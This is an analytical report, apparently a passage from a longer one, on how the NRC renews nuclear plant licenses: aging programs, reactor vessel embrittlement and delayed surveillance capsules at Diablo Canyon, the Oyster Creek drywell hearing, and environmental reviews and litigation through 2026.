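| Administrative controls | The owner keeps formal procedures and records, and managers approve changes. |
| Operating experience | Engineers use leaks and inspection results from this plant and others to improve the program. |

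An inspection is only one part of a program. Workers who dig up a pipe and measure its wall may not know whether to repair it if the program sets no minimum thickness. If they don't record the measurement, they can't compare it with later ones to tell how fast the pipe is losing metal.

Owners usually meet three of the ten elements (corrective actions, confirmation and administrative controls) by extending the plant's existing quality assurance program to cover aging. The staff may accept these elements partly because of that program, even though the renewal review does not re-examine how well it has worked.

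### From application to renewed license

Owners do not submit most of their supporting analysis to the NRC. The Nuclear Energy Institute tells them to keep it available in a form that the NRC can audit. An owner must update a pending application each year to reflect changes to the licensing basis that materially affect the application's contents.

NRC staff audit the programs and send the owner written questions, after a project manager checks that each question is within the scope of the rule. For first renewals, inspectors from the NRC's regional offices also report on the plant. The staff then explain their conclusions in a safety evaluation report. Part 54 has also required a review by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts. Gayed (2026) reported in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, an investor newsletter article,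 that a new NRC rule ends this requirement and is open for comment until December 17.

To renew a license under Section 54.29, the Commission must find that the owner has identified the actions needed to manage aging and to deal with calculations that assumed a limited life, and that it has taken those actions or will take them. These actions must give "reasonable assurance" that the plant will keep operating in line with its licensing basis. The application must also satisfy the environmental rules, and the NRC must have addressed any challenge to its regulations that the Commission allowed in the case. This finding is much narrower than the one required for a first license, and it does not guarantee that no part will fail. The NRC changed the wording in 1995 after the Department of Energy pointed out that the draft could suggest such a guarantee.

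The words "will take" give owners considerable flexibility. An owner facing an unsolved aging problem may show that a part will remain acceptable until some date in the extended period and describe feasible ways to deal with the problem after that, without choosing one before the NRC renews the license. This avoids committing the owner to a repair method that may be out of date fifteen years later, but the agency may approve the extra years before anyone has settled on a solution.

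Section 54.30 requires the owner to act under the current license if engineers reviewing the pump find that its casing might fail before that license expires. The owner still has to explain in the application how it will manage the casing in the extra years.

After approval, a summary of each aging program goes into the plant's safety analysis report. The owner may later change a program under the same rules as other plant changes, often without asking the NRC first. In 1995, the NRC decided to review these programs but to drop the formal approval of specific procedures that the 1991 rule had envisaged.

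The NRC therefore has to check later whether owners did what they promised. Its inspectors visit before the extended period begins, partly during a refueling outage, when they can watch work on equipment that is inaccessible while the reactor runs. They check a sample of the license conditions, commitments and aging programs. They return some years into the extended period. For the buried pipe, they might ask for the excavation records and check whether the owner repaired the damage it found.

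Owners must also update the safety report when they find equipment that the original review missed, or when a change to the licensing basis brings more equipment into scope. The NRC has not applied this duty to newly installed equipment, because it considers ordinary programs enough for a part's first forty years of service. That reasoning fits poorly with its 1995 statement that aging has no technical link to the length of a license. The agency now proposes to include some new equipment, because longer renewals could keep it in use well past forty years. The proposal would also let owners put less detail in these updates if they keep the full evaluation for inspectors.

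### What the review leaves out

The NRC gave a reason for each of the main exclusions:

| Subject | NRC's reason for leaving it out |
|---|---|
| Emergency planning | The Commission considered it in the 1991 rule, and the existing requirements continue to apply. Emergency-planning equipment gets a review only if it meets the ordinary scoping test. |
| Security, radiation protection and quality assurance | These requirements do not age physically, and they carry over into the renewed term. |
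| Quality of management | Inspectors observe how well the owner runs the plant throughout the term. |
| Adequacy of the original design | The Commission judged the design at first licensing and changes the licensing basis when new information calls for it. |
| Compliance with the licensing basis | Inspection and enforcement deal with violations as they arise. |
| Population around the plant | Owners must already keep this information current in the safety analysis report. |
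| Cost of the plant's electricity | Utilities and economic regulators are responsible for it. |
| General safety issues unrelated to aging | The NRC resolves them through a separate process. |

The point about physical aging is true, but it doesn't show that a security plan is still good enough, because attackers may have new weapons. The answer on population is weaker, because an owner can record that the nearby population has doubled without changing anything else. In both cases the NRC is relying on continuing oversight to catch the problem.

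Leaving out management quality is a particular problem for an aging review, because an aging program consists largely of work that people must do carefully for twenty years, often on equipment that seems to be running well. The staff can judge whether the owner has designed a good program, but a good design is weak evidence that a poorly run plant will carry it out.

### Where the method can fail

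A review built around known combinations of material and environment is least reliable when a part ages in a way nobody has catalogued. The NRC acknowledged in 1995 that there might be aging mechanisms "yet to be identified or fully understood," and it relied on monitoring to reveal the damage. Whether monitoring reveals damage to the buried pipe depends heavily on where the owner digs. If corrosion is worst under a road where nobody expected it, clean samples from elsewhere could be falsely reassuring.

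The operating-experience element is the main protection, since an unexpected problem at one plant should change inspections at the others. This can work well when the first failure is a small leak, but it is much less reassuring for a part such as a reactor vessel, whose first failure could be the accident that inspections are meant to prevent.

An owner can also fail to carry out a program that would have worked. Davis-Besse had a program for controlling boric acid corrosion when acid ate into its reactor vessel lid, but workers did not fully clean the lid or inspect the metal underneath. More detail in a renewal application would probably not have helped, because someone had to go to the plant and compare the written program with the condition of the lid.

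## Testing forty-year calculations against sixty and eighty years

An owner seeking renewal must also revisit calculations that assumed a forty-year life. An engineer in 1970, for example, might have shown that a nozzle could withstand all the heating and cooling it would undergo in forty years.

The NRC calls such a calculation a time-limited aging analysis. The eCFR's *Requirements for Renewal of Operating Licenses for Nuclear Power Plants* (1995), the government's online text of Part 54, sets six conditions. The calculation must:

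- concern equipment within the scope of renewal;
- consider the effects of aging;
- rest on an assumption tied to the current license term, such as forty years;
- have mattered to the owner in deciding that something was safe;
- support a conclusion about whether the equipment can do its job;
- form part of the plant's current licensing basis.

These conditions apply only to existing calculations. If nobody foresaw a form of damage, such as the chemical reaction that cracked concrete at Seabrook in New Hampshire, there is no forty-year calculation to revisit, and the ordinary aging review has to cover it.

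### Three ways to resolve an analysis

Section 54.21(c)(1) gives the owner three options. The owner can show that the old calculation still holds for the longer period, redo it through the new end date, or show that a program will manage the aging.

Metal fatigue, the gradual cracking of metal under repeated stress, shows how the options differ. Suppose the nozzle's designers allowed for 200 cycles of heating up and cooling down. If the plant has been through only 80 by year thirty-five and should reach about 140 by year sixty, the old calculation still holds. If the owner expects 230 by year sixty, engineers can redo the calculation for that number. If the nozzle fails the new calculation, the owner can count the cycles as they occur and inspect, repair or replace the nozzle before it reaches its limit.

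The same options apply to electrical cables that must work during an accident. Makers typically heated and irradiated sample cables to imitate forty years of service, then exposed them to accident conditions. An owner may be able to show that the installed cables have run cooler than was assumed in the test and so have life left. Otherwise it can replace them.

Managing the aging gives less assurance in advance than a calculation does, because the owner commits to looking for damage without first showing that the part will last. That is reasonable for a nozzle or a cable but harder to accept for the reactor vessel, the thick steel container around the core, which an owner cannot practically replace. If the vessel broke open, operators could not rely on the emergency cooling systems to keep the core covered, because their designers did not plan for such a large failure.

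### How neutrons make a vessel brittle

Vessel steel is tough when hot because the metal around a crack stretches before it tears, which absorbs energy. When cold, the steel is brittle, and a crack can run through the wall almost at once.

Neutrons from the core raise the temperature at which the reactor vessel's steel changes from brittle to tough. They knock atoms out of position and cause copper atoms to gather in tiny clusters, and both effects make the metal harder to stretch. The damage is worst in the "beltline," the part of the vessel that surrounds the core.

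A vessel in normal operation is hot enough for even heavily irradiated steel to stay tough. The danger comes from sudden cooling while the vessel is under pressure. Suppose a valve sticks open and emergency pumps inject cold water. The inner surface of the wall cools, but the hot metal behind it keeps it from shrinking, which puts it under tension. If the pumps then restore the pressure, they stretch the wall further. A small flaw from manufacture could now lie in cold, brittle metal under high stress. This is the pressurized thermal shock that brings some equipment into the scope of renewal. The rule on it covers pressurized-water reactors, which keep their cooling water under enough pressure to stop it from boiling.

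### The formula

The eCFR's *Fracture toughness requirements for protection against pressurized thermal shock events*, the text of section 50.61, requires owners to calculate a "reference temperature" for each plate, forging and weld in the beltline. A higher value means that the steel stays brittle up to a higher temperature. In degrees Fahrenheit, the formula is:

**Reference temperature = initial value + margin + CF × f^(0.28 − 0.10 log₁₀ f)**

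The initial value describes the steel before irradiation, and the margin allows for uncertainty. CF, the chemistry factor, depends on how much copper and nickel the steel contains. For a weld with 0.60 percent nickel, the factor is 82°F at 0.06 percent copper and 164°F at 0.21 percent. The variable *f* is the fluence, the number of fast neutrons that have struck each square centimeter of the inner wall, in units of 10^19. The owner must use the fluence expected on the day the license expires, so a longer license raises the result.

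The limit is 270°F for plates, forgings and axial welds, which run up and down the vessel, and 300°F for circumferential welds, which run around it. Internal pressure creates about twice as much stress around a cylinder as along its length, so a crack along an axial weld is more dangerous than one along a circumferential weld.

A hypothetical axial weld has an initial value of 20°F, a chemistry factor of 150°F and a margin of 56°F, which is twice the standard deviation of 28°F that the rule assigns to welds.

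| Years of operation | Fluence (*f*) | Increase from neutrons | Reference temperature | Against the 270°F limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 178.4°F | 254.4°F | Passes |
| 60 | 3 | 193.6°F | 269.6°F | Passes |
| 80 | 4 | 203.4°F | 279.4°F | Fails |

The weld passes at sixty years by less than half a degree and would cross the limit within the following year. The limit is a screening threshold beyond which the owner and the NRC can no longer rely on the standard calculation alone, but the steel does not change abruptly there. The same steel in a circumferential weld would pass at eighty years with about twenty degrees to spare.

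In the formula, later neutrons also do less damage than earlier ones. The first 2 units of fluence raise the reference temperature by 178°F, but doubling the fluence to 4 raises it by only another 25°F. The result at eighty years therefore depends heavily on whether the formula levels off at the right rate.

### Options for a vessel over the limit

Owners must update this calculation whenever they ask to change the license's expiration date, so the owner would discover the problem with the hypothetical weld when applying to run for eighty years. The owner must first take any reasonably practicable steps to reduce the number of neutrons reaching the wall, such as putting partly used fuel at the edge of the core.

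These steps work much better if they start early. To keep the hypothetical weld below 270°F until year eighty, the owner would have to cut the neutron rate by about half from year forty onward. An owner who waited until year sixty would have to cut it by about 97 percent, which is hardly possible in a working reactor.

If reducing the neutrons isn't enough, the owner must submit a safety analysis at least three years before the weld crosses the limit. The analysis may propose changes to equipment or operation, and the NRC's director of reactor regulation may then approve operation above the limit. The owner can also anneal the vessel, heating it to restore some of the steel's toughness.

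Measurements from the plant's own steel can change the result too. If they meet the rule's credibility tests, the owner must use them to fit a new chemistry factor, and the standard deviation for a weld falls from 28°F to 14°F. If the chemistry factor stayed the same, the halved margin would give the hypothetical weld a reference temperature of about 251°F at eighty years, and it would pass easily. But if the measurements raised the chemistry factor above about 164°F, the weld would fail even with the smaller margin.

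Owners of older plants can instead follow section 50.61a. The NRC created it in *Alternate fracture toughness requirements for protection against pressurized thermal shock events* (2010) because the agency had concluded that the existing limits rested on "unnecessarily conservative" fracture analyses. Section 50.61a uses different limits and a more detailed model of embrittlement, which accounts for manganese, phosphorus and operating temperature as well as copper and nickel.

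In return, the owner must examine the vessel for flaws. Under the eCFR's current text of *Alternate fracture toughness requirements for protection against pressurized thermal shock events*, an owner who finds more or larger flaws than the rule allows must show that a crack would go through the wall less than once in a million years of operation. The owner also needs a license amendment and must apply for it at least three years before the vessel is due to exceed the older limit.

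It is fair to be suspicious when a regulator relaxes a limit as plants approach it, but here the owner has to inspect that particular vessel for flaws, which the older calculation doesn't require. A brittle vessel with no significant flaws may well be safer than a somewhat tougher one with a large crack.

### Where the formula underestimates damage

NRC staff have known for some years that the section 50.61 formula becomes less accurate at high fluence. The formula dates from 1988 and is based on 177 measurements, according to *RPV Embrittlement* (Rudland 2022), a presentation by an NRC materials specialist. Few reactors at the time had run long enough to provide data for sixty or eighty years of operation.

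*Impacts of Embrittlement on Reactor Pressure Vessel Integrity from a Risk-Informed Perspective* (Rudland, Hiser and colleagues, 2022) compared the formula with a much larger set of measurements from American and foreign reactors. The formula began to underestimate the damage at a fluence of about 3 × 10^19, and the error became statistically significant at about 6 × 10^19. Rudland's presentation projected that 6 percent of American reactors would pass the higher figure within sixty years of operation and 22 percent within eighty.

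The evidence is strong for plates and forgings but too sparse to support a conclusion about welds. The measurements also scatter more than the rule allows for. About 19 percent fell more than two standard deviations from the prediction, compared with an expected rate of about 5 percent.

E900-15, a newer formula from the standards body ASTM International, fits the measurements better. Rudland and colleagues applied it to about 200 materials from 21 reactors, chosen mostly for their high fluence. For the materials that limit how long each vessel can run, it gave reference temperatures up to 60°F higher than the old formula in plates and forgings, and up to 40°F higher in welds. For many welds with fluences below 4 × 10^19 it gave lower values, so correcting the error would help some plants.

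The staff then estimated how often thermal shock would drive a crack through each vessel after eighty years of operation. They tried three embrittlement formulas, and none put any of the 21 reactors above the limit of one in a million per year. The highest estimate, 0.37 in a million, came from the old formula. This is good evidence that the error matters little for thermal shock across the fleet.

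Ordinary shutdowns worried the staff more. As a vessel cools, operators must keep the pressure below limits that depend on how brittle the steel is. If an owner underestimates the embrittlement, those limits will be too high. The staff still expected the risk to be low at most plants, because a vessel would need both a sizable crack and an unusually severe cooldown to fail. But at a plant with measurements only from its early years, the underestimate could exceed 150°F by year eighty, and the risk could then exceed one in a million per year. Rudland and colleagues found no plant where this had happened. They had "high confidence" that plants operating at the time were safe, but thought this confidence would weaken without more measurements.

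### Test specimens and their delays

The measurements come from surveillance capsules, small containers of vessel steel that builders placed inside the reactor before it started up. The capsules usually sit closer to the core than the wall, so their steel ages faster and gives advance warning of changes in the wall. Workers remove a capsule during a refueling outage, and a laboratory breaks notched bars from it with a pendulum at various temperatures to measure how far the brittle range has moved.

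The NRC's regulation on capsules relies on a 1982 standard written for forty-year lives. The standard allows the last capsule to stay in the reactor until its fluence reaches as much as twice the vessel's fluence at "end of life." Owners and the NRC have treated "end of life" as the end of the license, so each renewal can push the last test later. For an eighty-year license, the capsule could stay in until it had absorbed as many neutrons as the vessel would in 160 years. The standard also lets an owner remove the last capsule without ever testing it.

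Renewal therefore makes the owner recalculate the embrittlement, but it also lets the owner postpone the measurement that would check the calculation.

Rudland's presentation gives examples. The owner of Turkey Point, in Florida, had delayed one capsule four times, and the owners of Robinson, Surry and North Anna had each delayed capsules twice. At one unnamed plant licensed for eighty years, the latest measurements represented only about 25 years of operation.

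Owners have a technical reason to wait. Each vessel holds only a few capsules, and steel that has received an eighty-year dose is better evidence of the vessel's condition at year eighty than steel with a forty-year dose. But an owner who saves the last capsule for that test may go decades without a measurement, during the years when it could still reduce the neutron rate cheaply.

NRC staff have little power to refuse a delay. In a 1996 case about the Perry plant in Ohio, the Commission held that the staff should check only whether a new schedule conforms to the standard, not whether the delay is wise. In their guidance for second renewals, the staff say that owners should not postpone testing the relevant capsule to reach a higher fluence, but this guidance is not binding. An owner can promise a test in its renewal application and later ask to change the date.

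The rules for using the results have another weakness. A measurement that differs too much from the fitted curve can fail the credibility tests. The owner may then use the general formula instead, even if the measurement differed because the formula is wrong at high fluence. More measurements would not fix this unless the NRC also changed the formula or the credibility tests.

### The Commission's slow decision

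On March 8, 2022, the staff asked the Commission in SECY-22-0019 for permission to change the rules. They proposed to require more capsule tests during long-term operation and to correct the formula only for high-fluence vessels. The Commission had already included vessel embrittlement in its 2014 list of technical issues for second renewals.

Chairman Hanson approved the plan in October 2022 (*Chairman Hanson's Comments on SECY-22-0019*, 2022). Commissioner Caputo approved part of it and disapproved part in April 2024, and the last vote came on July 8, 2025 (NRC, *Commission Voting Record*, 2025). The Commission announced its approval a week later, more than three years after the staff asked for it.

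Poehler (2026), in *Reactor Pressure Vessel Embrittlement Rulemaking*, summarized the decision for the industry. The Commission endorsed the staff's proposal and told them to ensure that measurements cover each plant's projected operating period. It also wanted owners to have a choice of calculation methods and asked the staff to explore whether AI analysis of existing embrittlement data could supplement future specimen tests. Such analysis may help find patterns in old measurements, but it cannot show how a particular vessel's steel behaves at a dose that nobody has tested.

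A month before approving the plan, the Commission denied a petition to let owners use E900-15 in place of the old formula (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). The new rulemaking could still allow this, since the Commission has asked for more than one method.

The delay matters because the staff warned in 2022 that postponed tests could affect confidence in some vessels "about 10 years from now," a warning Commissioner Crowell quoted in a vote sheet that the NRC published. Poehler reported that by June 2026 the agency had still not set a schedule for the new rule, though the staff had just released a paper of preliminary ideas. The NRC then arranged a meeting, *RPV Embrittlement and Surveillance for Long-Term Operation* (2026), for November 17 to discuss new formulas and direct tests of toughness.

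EPRI (2025), the electric utilities' research institute, acknowledged to a technical audience that long-term operation may require measurements at higher fluence to confirm the formulas. An EPRI program should supply 27 more data points, but not until after 2028.

### The dispute at Diablo Canyon

The best-known argument over a delayed capsule is about Unit 1 at Diablo Canyon, a California plant owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). The company had tested three capsules by the early 2000s. It was due to remove the next one, Capsule B, in 2007, but the NRC approved postponements in 2008, 2010, 2012 and 2023.

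In a letter requesting one of these delays, PG&E (2011) argued that the three earlier capsules had already met every recommendation for the plant's forty-year license. The argument was sound on compliance but less convincing on safety, because the company wanted to run the reactor for longer than forty years and Capsule B was supposed to show how the steel would hold up over that longer period.

Opponents of the plant hired Digby Macdonald, a materials scientist, who thought the earlier results suggested that Unit 1 would approach the embrittlement limits by the end of its first license. In a later declaration, Macdonald (2024) said that PG&E had not shown it would manage the vessel's aging adequately and that the reactor should close until the company tested Capsule B and did other checks.

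An NRC review board rejected the request for a shutdown. The NRC said that its staff had considered these concerns when they approved the 2023 delay, and that the concerns did not amount to a violation. This did not fully answer Macdonald, who argued that the reactor might be unsafe even if PG&E had followed its approved schedule. The agency also refused to hold a hearing on the delay because, according to the order that Friends of the Earth (2023) challenged, the new schedule had not amended the license.

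San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a local group opposed to the plant, quotes a passage in which the judges of the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals shared the concerns about "repeatedly postponing Capsule B's withdrawal" and noted that PG&E had not tested a Unit 1 capsule for about two decades.

Diablo Canyon is not a high-fluence plant, however. The NRC expected fluence after forty years to be about 1.26 × 10^19 for Unit 1 and 1.40 × 10^19 for Unit 2. At the same rate, Unit 1 would reach about 1.9 × 10^19 after sixty years, which is below the level at which the formula starts to lose accuracy. The dispute is about whether the steel in Unit 1's vessel behaves as the formula predicts. A low fluence makes a serious error less likely but doesn't rule it out.

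PG&E finally removed Capsule B in April 2025. In *Testing Results Further Support Diablo Canyon Safety and Reliability*, the company announced that both reactors met the standards for running through 2045, but it gave no measured temperatures or margins. The NRC renewed both licenses on April 2, 2026 (NRC, 2026). According to *Current Status*, a set of slides by Hayes, the plant's senior resident inspector, the NRC did not receive the summary report on the capsule until that June and expected to finish its review by October 1.

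The NRC could renew the licenses before seeing the capsule results because the renewal standard accepts actions still to come, and it could have ordered changes later if the results had been bad. Still, PG&E had removed the capsule a year earlier, and waiting a few more months would have let the agency check the prediction before relying on it for another twenty years. A state safety committee was reviewing the results that October, according to KCBX's *Safety committee reviews embrittlement data from Diablo Canyon* (2026). Even if the results are as good as PG&E says, they do not justify the earlier delays, because nobody knew them while the reactor was running.

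## Hearings, environmental reviews and lawsuits over renewal

Opponents of Diablo Canyon could not get a hearing on the delayed capsule because the NRC did not regard the delay as a license amendment. The Atomic Energy Act does entitle any person "whose interest may be affected" to ask for a hearing on a renewal application. The limits on the safety review also limit what that person can argue. A separate environmental review covers some of what the safety review leaves out.

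### Getting a hearing

The NRC publishes a notice inviting requests for a hearing. For Oyster Creek, it allowed sixty days. A petitioner has to show standing, meaning a personal stake in the outcome, and offer at least one valid "contention," a specific claim that something in the application is wrong. In the Third Circuit's *New Jersey Environmental Federation v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2011), a ruling on Oyster Creek, the judges listed what the petitioner must do for each contention:

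- state a specific issue of law or fact;
- briefly explain the basis for it;
- show that it is within the scope of the proceeding;
- show that it matters to a finding the NRC has to make;
- give the supporting facts or expert opinions, with sources;
- show a genuine dispute with the applicant.

A group therefore needs much of its evidence, and usually an expert, within the first sixty days. After that, it can add a contention only if it acts promptly on information materially different from what was available before. Once the hearing record has closed, it must also raise a significant issue and show that the new evidence would probably have changed the result.

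An Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, a panel of administrative judges with legal and technical backgrounds, decides which contentions to admit and then hears them. The losing side can petition the Commission for review, and must do so before going to a federal appeals court.

States and counties can also offer contentions, or join a case by adopting someone else's. If the adopted contentions are dismissed, the state or county can lose its place in the case, as Monroe County did when a licensing board dismissed an environmental group's contentions about Turkey Point.

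### What a petitioner may argue

In CLI-01-17, a 2001 decision on Turkey Point's first renewal, the Commission applied the safety review's limits to hearings. Petitioners can dispute how an owner will manage aging, but they cannot challenge the plant's current licensing basis or argue that the plant is violating it.

Under this ruling, a group can argue that an owner will inspect a corroding wall too rarely, but not that the licensing basis sets the wall's minimum thickness too low, even though the right inspection schedule depends on that minimum.

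The restriction follows from the narrow safety review, since there is little point in a hearing on something the NRC will not decide. But it also keeps out evidence against the review's premise that oversight handles everything else. For example, the groups opposing Oyster Creek's renewal cited an audit by the NRC's inspector general when they asked the Commission to suspend the case and overhaul the staff's reviews. The Commission refused, partly because petitioners may not challenge the adequacy of the staff's review.

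A petitioner who wants to dispute an NRC regulation in a renewal case needs a waiver under section 2.335. According to the D.C. Circuit in *Beyond Nuclear, Inc. v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026), the petitioner submits an affidavit that sets out special circumstances "with particularity" and shows that, because of them, applying the rule would not serve its purpose. A waiver could help at a plant with an unusual feature, but it is much less useful against a problem that many plants share, because such a problem is hard to present as a special circumstance.

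### The steel shell at Oyster Creek

At Oyster Creek, opponents got one contention to a full hearing. It concerned the drywell shell, a steel structure around the reactor that is about 100 feet tall and shaped like an upside-down light bulb. It is meant to contain radioactive material if a cooling pipe breaks. The builders had packed sand against the outside of the shell near its base to support it. In the late 1980s the owner discovered that water had leaked from a cavity above the shell that workers flood during refueling. The water had escaped through cracks in the cavity's lining and soaked the sand, and the wet sand had corroded the steel. The owner removed the sand, cleared blocked drains and coated the steel with epoxy.

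When a later owner, AmerGen, applied for renewal in July 2005, it believed the corrosion had stopped. It planned to inspect the coating by eye but not to measure the steel underneath. That November, six groups, including the Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), argued that AmerGen should keep measuring the shell with ultrasound. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2006) granted the groups a hearing and denied one to the state of New Jersey.

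AmerGen then kept improving its plan. In December 2005, less than four weeks after the groups filed, it promised one more set of measurements before the renewed term began. In April 2006 it promised measurements every ten years. The board ruled that this made the original contention moot, but gave the groups twenty days to challenge the new plan. Three days before they filed, AmerGen added another set of measurements. It eventually committed to measuring the shell every four years.

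According to the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2009), the board divided the groups' new contention into seven challenges and admitted one, about whether the measurements would be frequent enough. It rejected the other six mainly because they relied on old information. The groups' lawyer, Richard Webster, said in a statement published by NIRS that he could not believe the board expected the groups to have known in November 2005 how the owner would take and analyze measurements it had not yet promised.

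Webster was right about the methods of analysis, because the original application proposed no future measurements to analyze. The board had a better case on the minimum thickness, because the owner had used the same figures since the early 1990s and the groups had referred to them in their first petition.

The board held a two-day hearing in Toms River, New Jersey, in September 2007. AmerGen presented fifteen witnesses, the NRC staff five, and the groups one, the corrosion consultant Rudolf Hausler. The judges had refused the groups' request for a hearing more like a trial, and they questioned the witnesses themselves, with suggestions from the parties.

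The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Initial Decision* (2007) rests on a short calculation:

| Quantity | Inches |
|---|---|
| Design thickness of the shell in the sand-bed region | 1.154 |
| Thinnest average at any spot measured from inside, 1992–2006 | 0.800 |
| Minimum average thickness to prevent buckling | 0.736 |
| Margin | 0.064 |
| Most metal that corrosion could remove in four years | 0.014 |

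The last figure assumes a loss of 0.0035 inch a year, which would use up the margin in about eighteen years. The board also doubted that corrosion would resume, since the sand was gone and the epoxy protected the steel. It ruled for AmerGen on December 18, 2007.

Hausler thought the shell might already be too thin. He had mapped its thickness using measurements taken from outside, but workers had chosen those points because they were thin and had then ground off another tenth to a fifth of an inch to fit the probe. The board reasonably found that his maps made the shell look thinner than it was.

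The groups' more serious objection was to the minimum of 0.736 inch, which came from a General Electric analysis. They could not contest it at the hearing because it was part of the licensing basis. In January 2007, Sandia National Laboratories finished a study for the NRC that used a less favorable assumption about how well the shell resists buckling. Citing the study, the groups argued that the minimum average for each section should be about 0.844 inch. Four of the nineteen spots that AmerGen measured from inside in 2006 averaged less than that, although AmerGen's predecessor had picked those spots because they were the thinnest. The board refused to admit the contention, ruling that General Electric's assumption was not new.

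This does not mean that the shell was unsafe, since Sandia's model gave it a safety factor of 2.15, above the required 2.0. But a hearing about whether the safety margin would last should have been able to examine how the NRC had arrived at it.

One of the three judges, Anthony Baratta, came close to saying so. He joined the decision "in the main" and agreed that more corrosion was unlikely, but he was not satisfied that AmerGen had fully shown that the shell would keep its required safety factor. Nobody had yet analyzed the shell in its actual condition, because General Electric had assumed a uniform thickness and large areas had not been measured recently, or ever. The NRC staff had already required a three-dimensional analysis to be done before the renewed term began, and Baratta wanted AmerGen to test how the result changed with different estimates for the unmeasured areas.

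His point seems right, because a four-year interval is reassuring only if engineers know how much metal there was at the start. The Commission sent the question back to the board. In a later memorandum, the board found AmerGen's planned studies sufficient but recommended that the staff review the finished analysis in depth.

Before the Commission ruled, an inspection found a rust stain and a small blistered area in the epoxy. The staff judged the corrosion to be of very low safety significance. The groups asked to reopen the record, and the Commission refused. Commissioner Gregory Jaczko dissented in part because he would have admitted the inspection report. The Commission upheld the board in 2009.

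On May 18, 2011, the Third Circuit rejected the groups' appeal. The judges had asked the parties whether the Fukushima accident that March affected the case, and concluded that it gave no reason to overturn the renewal. They found the NRC's procedural rulings reasonable. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Court rejects challenge to Oyster Creek license renewal* (2011), they also declined to "second-guess technical decisions" within the agency's expertise.

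The groups lost, but during the case the owner went from planning no further ultrasonic measurements to planning a set every four years. At the hearing it also agreed to inspect the drains for blockage as a condition of its license. The NRC staff were reviewing the same program, so the groups were not solely responsible for these changes, but the timing of the first promise suggests that their petition helped. Being granted a hearing also entitled the groups to see company documents about monitoring the shell.

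### The environmental track

The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them, but does not require them to choose the least harmful option. For a renewal, the NRC decides whether the environmental harm would be so great that keeping renewal as an option for energy planners would be unreasonable. This standard is easy for applicants to meet, but the review covers subjects the safety review does not, such as groundwater and endangered species.

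The NRC does much of this work once for all plants, in a generic environmental impact statement. "Category 1" issues have essentially the same effects at every plant, or at every plant of a certain type, and the NRC does not normally analyze them again. "Category 2" issues need a separate analysis for each plant, which the NRC publishes as a supplement. The applicant must also report any "new and significant information" it knows of, including about Category 1 issues.

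When the NRC proposed this system in 1991, it planned to settle 80 of 104 issues generically. Many commenters complained that this would deny them a chance to take part in individual cases. The final rule of 1996, *Environmental Review for Renewal of Nuclear Power Plant Operating Licenses*, settled 68 of 92 issues generically. As concessions, the NRC agreed to write a full supplemental statement for each plant, publish a draft for public comment, consider new information, and review the generic findings every ten years.

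The NRC issued the current version in 2024, revising it to cover second renewals after its *Memorandum and Order* (2022) on Turkey Point reversed an earlier ruling on how the environmental rules applied to them. It covers 80 issues, of which 59 are generic and 20 need a review at each plant. The NRC (2024) estimated that the revision would save the industry $89.5 million and the agency $36 million.

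Generic review makes sense where plants are alike, and it stops opponents and owners from arguing the same point at dozens of sites. But someone who lives near a reactor may have no reason to follow a national rulemaking years before the reactor's owner applies for renewal.

Courts have disagreed about whether the environmental review has to cover terrorist attacks. New Jersey wanted the NRC to study the consequences of a terrorist air attack on Oyster Creek. According to Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009), the Third Circuit ruled that the agency did not have to, which conflicted with a 2006 Ninth Circuit decision in a case brought by San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace.

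### The 2026 ruling on severe accidents

In the 2024 revision, the NRC moved severe accidents, those that badly damage the reactor core, from Category 2 to Category 1 and classed their environmental impact as "small" at every plant. Such an accident could do enormous harm, but the NRC multiplies that harm by the probability of an accident, which it considers very low.

The Sierra Club and Beyond Nuclear, a group opposed to nuclear power, sued. They argued that the NRC had not properly considered how aging equipment and the stronger storms and floods that climate change may bring could make accidents more likely in later decades. They also objected that a plant that had already studied ways to reduce the risk or consequences of severe accidents would not have to do so again.

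At the argument in October 2025, Judge Patricia Millett seemed to share some of their concern. Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear License Renewal Case Hinges on Scope of Future Risk* (2025) quotes her asking how an assessment could be reasonable without looking at "the risk to come". But on July 21, 2026, she and two other judges ruled unanimously for the NRC.

The D.C. Circuit relied heavily on the size of the safety margin. The NRC's newer estimates of accident impacts were on average about 120 times lower than the upper limits it had used in 1996, which it had already considered small. Other factors might raise the risk four or five times, but even a fivefold increase would leave the estimates about 24 times below the 1996 limits. The challengers offered no estimate showing that aging or climate change could eliminate that margin.

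The NRC had assumed that equipment would fail at a constant rate as reactors aged. It argued that the aging programs required for renewal and the maintenance rule should keep failure rates roughly steady. The challengers cited a 2012 case in which the same court had rejected the NRC's reliance on its own monitoring to dismiss the risk of leaks from spent-fuel pools. The judges found that case different because this time the NRC had analyzed the accidents and had used its oversight programs only to support one assumption in the analysis.

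On climate change, the judges accepted the NRC's explanation that earthquakes and fires usually contribute much more to accident risk than storms and floods do. They also cited a 2025 decision in which the Supreme Court told courts not to micromanage how deeply an agency studies each environmental question.

The margin is a good answer to the claim that the generic finding is wrong for the fleet. It is less convincing for an individual plant, because 120 is an average and a reactor on a flood-prone coast may be far from average. The assumption of a constant failure rate also depends on owners carrying out their aging programs, as Davis-Besse's owner failed to do with its boric acid program. The judges answered that people can still seek a waiver or bring evidence about a particular plant. Local opponents must therefore show that their plant is an exception.

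Beyond Nuclear's *Court says NRC doesn’t have to factor climate extremes into licensing* (2026) called the ruling a "shocking disregard" for worsening weather. The judges decided only that the NRC had given adequate reasons for not studying climate change further in this document, not that climate change poses little danger to reactors.

### Proposals to shorten hearings and narrow reviews

In March 2026 the NRC proposed to speed up contested hearings, including those on renewals. An executive order from President Trump requires the agency to finish licensing actions within twelve months. According to Nuclear News' *NRC looks to streamline hearing timelines under new rule* (2026), the NRC would start a hearing as soon as possible after admitting a challenge, finish it within a few months, reduce the exchange of documents and speed up appeals. Independent judges would still preside. The NRC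 expects the changes to save the agency and the parties $51.7 million over five years. The comment period closed on April 2.

The case for faster hearings is reasonable. The Oyster Creek dispute lasted more than three years from the first petition to the Commission's decision, and much of that time went to arguments about whether contentions were late. But a tight schedule is hardest on a group with one expert and few lawyers, and giving parties fewer documents would remove one of the main benefits of becoming a party.

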